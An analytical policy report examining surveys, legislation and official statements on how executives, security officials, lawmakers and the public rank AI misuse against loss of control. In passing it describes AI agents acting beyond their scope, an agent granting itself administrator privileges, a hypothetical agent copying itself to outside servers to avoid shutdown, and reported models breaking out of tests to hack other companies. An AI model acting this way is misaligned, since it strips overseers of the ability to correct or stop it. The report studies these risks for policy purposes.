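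IBM also found an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year. It defines an incident as one in which an "unintended and/or harmful occurrence required human correction", which could include an agent booking the wrong meeting room. This definition does not easily cover an agent that nobody could correct, so the survey comes close to excluding loss of control in the strict sense. About 17% of incidents, or nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. Of these severe incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security, and 33% caused failures that spread to other systems.

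According to IBM, companies that build controls into their AI systems had 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual checks, and 25% fewer incidents. If both comparisons are between the same two groups, the first group had about a twentieth as many incidents per agent. Better controls may explain part of that difference, but so could simpler tasks or a different definition of an agent, so the comparison can't show that buying controls would produce the same result.

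EY, which sells risk consulting, has published two similar surveys. In March, *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) defined autonomous AI as systems that can perform "any intellectual task" at or above human level. This definition is close to what safety researchers worry about, but the findings are about ordinary management problems. Technology executives said that 52% of AI projects in individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, and 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year. In September, EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and reported that controls were not keeping pace with autonomous systems. It named reputation, cybersecurity and "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval) as the growing risks.

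The largest of these surveys, run by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported in November that 87% wanted a better way to "approve, monitor and control" how their organisation uses AI. Pogorelec names no sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

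This question covers control over employees as well as AI. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications. The app presumably did what the manager asked. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported "loss of visibility, control or agent permissions", a category that would include a company that had only lost track of which agents could read its payroll.

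| Survey | Respondents | What it counts | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, January | 2,360 executives | Lack of control or understanding among top three AI risks | 41% | Consulting on AI |
| EY, March | Technology executives | Confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data | 45% | Risk consulting |
| IBM, June | 2,000 technology executives | Incidents that needed human correction | 54 on average | AI and consulting |
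| Mascellino, on EMA | 202 technology and security leaders | Agent acted outside its scope | 65% | Security for AI agents |
| The News International, on Dataiku | 685 CIOs | Agent broke policy and affected business or customers | 31% | AI platform |
| Pogorelec, November | 3,600 decision-makers | Need for better approval, monitoring and control | 87% | No sponsor named |

### Could anyone stop it?

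A survey by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, comes closer to the strict meaning of loss of control. Of the more than 3,400 professionals surveyed, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it would take up to an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting AI down. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI security and auditing.

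Respondents who don't know how long a shutdown would take may still work at companies that can carry one out. They include auditors and privacy specialists, some of whom would not know the answer even if a colleague did. Similarly, the banks counted in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* may still be able to cut off a model's access to their systems without a dedicated switch. Both findings show poor preparation for an emergency, not that AI systems resist being stopped.

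### An agent deletes customer records

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to flag duplicate entries in its customer database. The task requires only permission to read records, but an employee saves time by giving the agent administrator access. Overnight, the agent mistakes 40,000 unique customer records for duplicates and deletes them. In the morning, staff withdraw its access and spend six hours restoring the records from a backup.

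*AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes a real case in which an agent "deleted everything". Its user later admitted that he was partly to blame for trusting it so much.

The retailer would probably log the cause as excessive permissions and the effect as data loss. Whether the surveys would count the event depends on their wording. IBM would count it because people had to correct it, and would call it severe because containment took more than four hours. EMA would also count it, because the agent went beyond its intended scope, even though it stayed within its authorised access. For Dataiku, it would depend on the retailer's policy. If the policy only banned giving agents administrator access, only the employee broke it.

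Security statistics might also include the event. The software company Gravitee polled 750 technology leaders and found that 88% had experienced or suspected a security or privacy breach by an agent. DIGIT reports that these breaches included databases deleted without permission.

The retailer could give each agent only the access its task requires, check every action when the agent attempts it, or require a person to approve large deletions. It could also buy a way to reverse the damage. Rubrik, a data security company that supported a study called *Power without control*, sells a product for "undoing agentic mistakes", according to a release carried by AAP. Any of these measures would probably have prevented the loss or shortened the repair.

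None of this is loss of control in the stronger sense, but other facts could change the classification.

| What investigators also find | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Operational risk |
| No backup exists, so the records are gone for good | Operational risk, with permanent damage |
| An attacker hid the instruction to delete in a customer's message | Misuse |
| The agent gave itself administrator access, and staff then shut it down | Disputed |
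| The agent copied itself to outside servers, and nobody can shut it down | Loss of control |

A missing backup makes the damage irreversible, but staff still control the agent.

The fourth case is the hardest to classify. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a similar example, in which an IT support agent expands its own privileges while trying to fix a problem. The agent is still trying to help, and staff can remove the privileges. But it has also overcome a limit that people set, which is one of the abilities an uncontrollable system would need. A log could accurately list both this case and the original one, in which an employee granted the access, as "excessive permissions". A company that wants early warning of loss of control would also have to record whether the agent took the access itself.

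### Preparation for the larger risk, or a matter of permissions

Everyday trouble with agents might prepare executives to take loss of control seriously. A CIO who has watched an agent ignore its limits has already seen that AI systems can act against their operators' intentions. *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk*, from Compare the Cloud, directly links a warning by the head of MI5 about AI that evades human oversight to the fact that many European professionals don't know how fast they could halt an AI system.

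Some business advice already borrows ideas from safety research. Kleppe and colleagues warn that an agent's goals may drift, that groups of agents may behave unpredictably, and that an agent could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. They recommend testing agents together before deployment, monitoring them constantly and planning for people to take over. According to The News International, Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, distinguishes between watching an agent and deciding whether it should keep running, and most companies are not set up to make that decision. A company that has practised shutting agents down would be better prepared for a more dangerous agent.

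Companies may instead come to see control as a matter of permissions and compliance. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes the problem facing security chiefs as agents with too many privileges, and the response as better cyber hygiene. The Cloud Security Alliance found that "compliance becomes the default" in companies without a security strategy for agents. An agent gaining autonomy can also be treated as a security problem. Kleppe and colleagues list "unauthorized autonomy escalation" as something attackers do with a compromised agent, which doesn't cover an agent that escalates its own autonomy unprompted.

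Executives may worry more about blame than about danger. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), based on a Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives, says that their fear has shifted from falling behind in AI to being held accountable for it. An audit trail helps with that fear by showing a regulator that the company took care, but it doesn't make the agent easier to stop.

At present the second reading fits companies' behaviour better. They mostly want control so that they can use more agents. Kleppe and colleagues warn that companies with weak governance will lack "the confidence to deploy AI agents at scale", and think it would be a mistake to give up on agents because of the risks. Pogorelec reports that 87% of respondents in the November survey wanted faster approval of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective controls, so about 79% of all respondents wanted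 both. These aims are compatible if better tools make approval quicker, but they don't suggest that many executives see agents as a reason to slow down.

For most incidents, this is a sensible response. The retailer's problem was excessive permissions, and fixing them is cheaper and more useful than worrying about extinction. But permissions only protect a company from agents that can't get around them. ESG Dive (2026) describes IBM's advice to treat governance as an engineered system that defines what agents can do and when they must pause, but a system capable of causing loss of control might not pause when it is supposed to.

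Experience with agents could even make executives overconfident. If people at a company successfully correct agents in 54 incidents a year, its executives might conclude that people always can, even with far more capable agents. No published survey seems to measure whether seeing an agent break the rules made executives more or less worried about AI that nobody can stop.

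## How legislators and security officials rank the two risks

American national security practitioners rank misuse well ahead of loss of control. In a 2026 survey of 111 practitioners, 72% placed misuse by adversaries, such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI, among the top three threats that AI poses to US national security. Among the leading answers, the closest to loss of control was people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which 39% chose. Yet the median respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

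An official may tell a researcher in confidence something that would be awkward to say at a hearing, and a politician may express alarm without voting for any measure in response. There is also much less survey evidence on policymakers than on the public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which was about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars.

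### Who took part in the security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey of practitioners with support from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The think tank invited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires, 16 of them through interviews. The questionnaire took 30 to 50 minutes, and participants were offered $150.

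Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in or for Congress. That 17% is only about 16 people, including staff, so the survey mostly covers security officials rather than legislators. Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive, said the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council (quoted in Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

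Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of security officials, which was not random, probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue, and 85% of respondents work on AI risks or opportunities. This probably affected the probabilities they gave more than how they ranked their worries. If the sponsor's interests had influenced who took part, the sample would presumably lean towards people who fear losing control, so misuse's large lead is fairly believable. But everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those listed first.

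The survey's timing may also have led respondents to rank misuse higher. The survey opened on 30 April 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. It closed on 15 July, just before OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that she was sure these incidents "would have influenced the results". They would most likely have increased concern about losing control, but nobody has repeated the survey.

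### Misuse comes first until the question is about war

What security practitioners worry about most depends on whose AI they are thinking about.

| Question | Respondents | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | All | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, security flaws in AI systems 39%, people ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Top three concerns about military use of AI | All | AI speeding up decisions beyond human command 62% |
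| AI-enabled cyber capabilities that pose a critical risk | 42, mostly cybersecurity experts | Finding and exploiting software flaws 52% |
| Top three AI risks to nuclear weapons systems | 42, mostly defence and weapons experts | Wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations 62%, too much trust in AI under time pressure 62% |

In the first question, the options tied for third place each got 39%, so any lower-ranked option got less. Respondents could choose both misuse and ceding agency, and at least 11% must have done so, since the two shares add up to 111%.

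Practitioners rank misuse first when they think about what adversaries could do with AI. When they think about their own armed forces using it, they worry more about people failing to keep up with the software or trusting it too much. In the nuclear section, respondents most feared an accidental launch or escalation, for instance after a false warning from an AI system. The cyber question can't be used to compare the two fears because it covered only capabilities an attacker would want.

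A House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. It is passive when people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much, and active when the AI system itself undermines human control. The practitioners' concerns about control are mostly about the passive kind. One was afraid of "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI". A general in that position might still be able to switch the system off, so this isn't necessarily loss of control in the strict sense, but in a nuclear crisis there might not be time to notice a mistake.

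Respondents were also unsure whether people could stop an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity section, 28% were somewhat confident that operators could regain control, and none were highly confident. Nearly half said regaining control would depend entirely on the system's design and setup.

### A one-in-three chance, not one in three people

The think tank's press release misreported the best-known result about losing control, saying that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". According to the full report, 33% was the median probability respondents gave, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. So between a quarter and about half of respondents thought it more likely than not that AI would escape human control within ten years.

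In a remark quoted by Mauro, Tkeshelashvili went further than the press release and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. Their median estimate of 33% doesn't support that. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, fits the data better, since 87% put the probability at 10% or higher. But it was about loss of control, and respondents had ranked misuse first, so someone who read only the headlines could get the order of their worries wrong.

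People can rank a threat lower and still think it fairly likely. Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. So roughly six in ten must have given at least a 10% chance to AI operating outside human control, but less than 10% to such a catastrophe. Many of them seem to imagine losses of control that don't kill millions. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

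Another widely quoted figure is that 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept. This covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. About 25 chose a higher range for the risk, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower one. The 61% is therefore 34 people, less than a third of all respondents. Even in a random sample of 56, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so it isn't clear that most security practitioners hold this view. The questions also covered any catastrophe caused by AI, whether from misuse, loss of control or an accident.

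When asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35% of respondents said less than 1%, 12% accepted 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, many more American local officials wanted the government to regulate AI, but they didn't clearly expect more harm from it. Hatz and colleagues surveyed random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships; 524 answered in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

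| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise of 18 points is far too large to be due to chance. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but officials answered the second survey in May and June 2023, amid that spring's warnings about extinction from AI. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences.

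Across the two surveys, 83% of respondents expected AI to increase surveillance in their communities between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected worse data privacy and security. More than half expected AI to make war between great powers more likely and to weaken American democracy. Misinformation is often misuse, while surveillance could be misuse or official policy, depending on who is watching whom. None of the questions about future effects mentioned AI systems escaping human control, so the results don't show how officials ranked that danger.

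Officials may have become a little gloomier about many things at once, even though the survey showed no clear change in expected harms. Expectations about jobs, incomes and misinformation each worsened by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but none of these changes was significant after Hatz and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests. That correction makes a real change harder to detect, as do the smaller samples for individual harms, which resulted from showing each official only some of the questions.

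They did become more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share expecting it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Fear of losing control could be part of this, but so could fear of unemployment or war. Hatz and colleagues also used this question to measure the result of an experiment, so the answers are harder to interpret than those to an ordinary survey question.

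More than half of the officials felt they did not know enough to make decisions about AI. Some may therefore have supported regulation without a particular danger in mind, because AI suddenly seemed important and they thought someone should supervise it.

### What members of Congress say in public

Few members of Congress have publicly discussed the possibility of very advanced AI in detail, and some of those who have are mainly worried about China. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It also scored members' concern about existential risk and their focus on competition with China.

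Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The blogger lists 21 members who take AGI seriously, almost evenly split between the parties. Seven of them, six Republicans and one Democrat, seem to worry mostly or only about losing an AI race. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if China got ahead, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Executives often express a similar fear of falling behind, which is different from a fear of misuse or loss of control in general.

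Members of Congress with technical backgrounds are among the most concerned about safety. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying machine learning, was clearly talking about loss of control when he criticised people in the industry who dismiss the risk by saying "we can always unplug it". Most of the members who scored highest on existential risk were Democrats, but the numbers are too small to show much about the parties.

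GPT-4o's scores can be misleading because the blogger recorded an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model gives 90 a probability of 60% and 30 a probability of 40%, the recorded score is 66. That could look like moderate concern, although the model assigned probability only to strong and weak concern. The blogger spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable but noisy, and did not report a comparison with independent human ratings.

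A better scoring method still couldn't show what members believe. One commenter who works in politics pointed out that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Members who say nothing may be unconcerned, uninformed or cautious. The existential-risk score also covers both misuse and loss of control.

Lawmakers raised a wider range of worries at a House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a story posted by Rep. Dave Min's office. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be entering sensitive data into chatbots, an operational risk. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about banning one form of misuse, AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Many lawmakers were also worried about Claude Mythos's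 hacking abilities.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it considered doing so immoral. This would be a loss of control only if soldiers couldn't override the system. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but still wanted the government to fund safety research.

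Members of both parties talked about catastrophe at the roundtable, months before the rogue AI incidents became public. But the participants all belonged to one subcommittee and nobody asked them to rank the risks, so their remarks don't indicate how common such fears are in Congress.

### Britain from Bletchley to MI5

The British government has recognised both risks since 2023, though it now describes its work more in terms of security. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Britain and the other countries attending signed a declaration that substantial risks could arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", without saying which was more serious.

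| Date | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain signs the Bletchley declaration and launches the AI Safety Institute | Official policy |
| February 2025 | The government renames it the AI Security Institute | Official policy |
| July 2025 | The research organisation RAND publishes a government-commissioned report on preparing for loss of control | Official research |
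| October 2025 | The head of MI5, the domestic security service, mentions loss of control | Public speech |
| December 2025 | The AI minister tells Parliament that loss of control "warrants close attention" | Public speech |

The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". According to the House of Lords Library, one of the institute's teams studies how to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on making them follow human intentions. This work suggests that misuse had not become the priority, even though people usually associate security with criminals, terrorists and hostile states. The new name is better evidence of how ministers wanted to present the institute than of which risks its researchers cared about.

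In October 2025, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, warned in his annual threat update of "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called this a potential future risk, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and described himself as a tech optimist. He asked for the danger to be taken seriously but did not rank it above terrorism, spying or the misuse of AI.

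British ministers have been equally careful. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said many experts took loss of control seriously, but he did not say how likely he thought it was. By January 2026 the government had still not published the binding rules for powerful AI models that Labour had promised before the 2024 election.

### What a politician's signature shows

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, has been asking British politicians to sign a statement about the technology. lgonza and a co-author report that the campaign began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 and had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The Commons signatories made up about 7% of MPs.

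lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They argue that the campaign recruited politicians unusually fast for its size, with about three people working on it full time. Speed is a sign of good campaigning, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the politicians feel.

The statement they signed is milder than ControlAI's own position and doesn't mention a ban. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It doesn't mention misuse or loss of control, so a signature doesn't show which of them an MP fears.

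Signing can also be an easy decision, since a Labour MP who signs is asking for something that was in the party's manifesto. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The briefings may have been very persuasive, or the request may have been easy to grant. The politicians who accepted a meeting were probably already more open to the argument than their colleagues.

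Some politicians have gone beyond signing a general statement and supported a specific power, which takes more commitment. In March 2026, Labour's Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who had. The rest may not have been asked to co-sponsor, so their absence doesn't prove that they lacked conviction.

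The signatures show that dozens of British politicians don't mind being publicly associated with warnings about superintelligent AI, which might have seemed eccentric a few years earlier. But they are weak evidence of private belief or government policy. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. Votes for strict rules against party instructions would be stronger evidence of the signatories' conviction.

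### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

President Trump's public statements became less dismissive of AI risk in the autumn of 2026, but he still opposed strict rules. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026).

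In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

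These statements are compatible if Trump has light or voluntary guardrails in mind. They don't show whether misuse or loss of control worries Trump more, because "bad elements" is too vague. The task force is a concrete step because it makes an official responsible for the subject, and the choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the administration sees AI risk partly as a national security matter. But it doesn't commit the government to any particular rule.

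Official American policy has been clearer about priorities. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment is a possible cause of losing control.

The practitioners in the think tank's survey were less one-sided. Among them, 29% leaned towards faster AI development, 32% towards safety and 38% wanted a balance. Only 10% wanted to give priority to AI systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. The gap may mean that security professionals are more cautious in private than their institutions are in public. Another possible reason is that the survey attracted people already worried about AI, some of whom had left government.

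In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning about loss of control. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, said that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

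Editors of a party journal are unlikely to publish an essay that the leadership firmly rejects, but such an essay doesn't bind any ministry. The warning could reflect real fear of runaway systems, a wish for more control over AI companies, or an attempt to look responsible in international talks. It is hard to tell which without confidential surveys of Chinese officials. The country's economic planning agency promised that month to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). That promise is firmer evidence that China will act on AI risk, but it doesn't show whether misuse or loss of control will get priority.

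## How perceptions widen or narrow the choice of AI policies

Americans support stricter rules for AI developers than Congress has been willing to pass. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% backed independent safety standards and 77% wanted development slowed or stopped, but in early December the main bills on frontier AI were still proposals. Public opinion would allow legislators to act against misuse and loss of control. The larger obstacles are that few people choose candidates based on AI policy, President Trump opposes strict rules, and legislators distrust the companies asking for such rules.

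### Which policies answer which risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) briefly matches misuse and loss of control to their remedies. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

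| Policy | Main risk | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Misuse | The model won't help a user build a weapon |
| Checks on customers | Misuse | The developer knows who is buying access to dangerous capabilities |
| Limits on open model weights | Misuse | Criminals can't download a model and strip out its safeguards |
| Criminal penalties for users | Misuse | Offenders risk prison |
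| Tests during training | Loss of control | Evaluators can find signs that a model resists shutdown before anyone relies on it |
| Limits on pace | Loss of control | People have time to study one model before it helps to build the next |
| Power to halt development | Loss of control | A government can stop a company that won't stop itself |
| International agreements | Loss of control | No country gains an advantage by skipping precautions |
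| Safety standards, outside evaluation, incident reporting | Both | Someone other than the developer learns what a model can do and what has gone wrong |

The misuse policies restrict people's access to dangerous capabilities, so they do little when the model itself is the problem. A customer check can't stop an agent that is already running inside the developer's own network. Limits on the pace of AI development do little about misuse, because a fraudster can go on using the models that already exist.

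Some policies are harder to classify as responses to either misuse or loss of control. Limits on open weights help with control as well as misuse, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't switch off the copies on other people's computers. Prison can be a penalty for people who misuse AI, but also for developers, as in an American proposal to ban superintelligence.

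Outside evaluation can help prevent both misuse and loss of control only if it happens early enough. Strangers can't normally misuse a model until the developer releases it, so a test just before release may be enough to prevent misuse. But a model can escape its developer's control while employees are still testing it or using it for research. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, with no customer involved. A law meant to prevent loss of control therefore has to cover training and internal use, and companies are likely to find that more intrusive than a check before release.

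Measures that address both misuse and loss of control should be easier to pass, because a legislator who fears terrorists and one who fears runaway AI can vote for the same bill. Some evidence supports this. California already has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and its governor ordered officials in September 2026 to implement it faster, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for mandatory tests in June, his list combined cybersecurity and biological weapons with loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The three leading bills in Congress also rely on evaluation, but none has passed, and their sponsors disagree about who should do the testing and whether federal standards should be binding.

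### What the public would support

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. The guardrails figure is less informative because that question mentioned no drawback, and almost anyone can support guardrails without having a particular rule in mind.

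Quinnipiac also gave people four options for the pace of development, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's late-September poll said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow.

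The 64% is well below Quinnipiac's combined 77%, but AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and mentioned safety in at least one option. Someone who thinks the pace has been about right so far might still want companies to be more careful with the next models.

Many people who worry more about misuse than about runaway AI still want AI development slowed or stopped. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, 33% chose autonomous agents, and at most 15% chose neither. Even if everyone in the last two groups wanted development slowed or stopped, they would account for only 48 of the 77 points. The other 29 must come from the 52% who were more concerned about humans, so more than half of that group wanted companies to slow down or stop.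 By the same arithmetic, nearly three quarters of them backed independent standards. The public's tendency to put misuse first is therefore no reason to think it would reject rules on the pace of development.

Britons seem to favor even stricter policies than Americans. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Perrigo (2025) reports in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 60% would outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" AI models, twice the share of Americans who chose to stop development in the Quinnipiac poll.

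| Poll | Policy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% |
| | Slow down | 47% |
| | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Rutgers, US, July 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's risks | 59% |
| Perrigo, Britain, January 2025 | Developers must prove a system is safe before release | 87% |
| | Ban AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
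| | Ban AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| | Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The gap between 60% and 30% probably reflects differences in the questions more than differences between the two countries. British respondents could support more than one proposal, while Americans had to choose a single option, and many who would accept a ban may have preferred slowing down. ControlAI, which wants a ban, also chose which proposals to test.

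The British answers also varied with how the AI was described. Support for a ban was 15 points higher for AI that can escape than for AI that is merely smarter than people, although campaigners fear superintelligence largely because it might escape. The most popular proposal, requiring proof of safety before release, could have the same effect as the least popular. If nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, the requirement would keep it off the market. Some of the 87% who supported the proposal may not have realised this, and might object if it blocked a product they wanted.

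Americans prefer regulation to innovation when they have to choose, but by a smaller margin than when they don't. Rutgers found that 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. This may be the most realistic of the survey questions put to Americans, since legislators also hear both arguments.

### Three bills in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main bills on frontier AI as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three therefore address both misuse and loss of control, but they differ in how much they would do about loss of control.

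The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original bipartisan bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored it, has since revised the bill. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

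Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. Schiff (2026) wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Approval before release would address misuse better than loss of control, because an agent can go rogue in a laboratory before it is released.

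The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or by the public, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

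The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, the systems that worry the sponsors now will be several generations old by then.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, alongside the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. The sponsors give different reasons for the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy talks about clear rules, outside checks and letting Utah set its own safeguards, and doesn't mention losing control of AI. A bill that serves several purposes can attract supporters who disagree about why it is needed.

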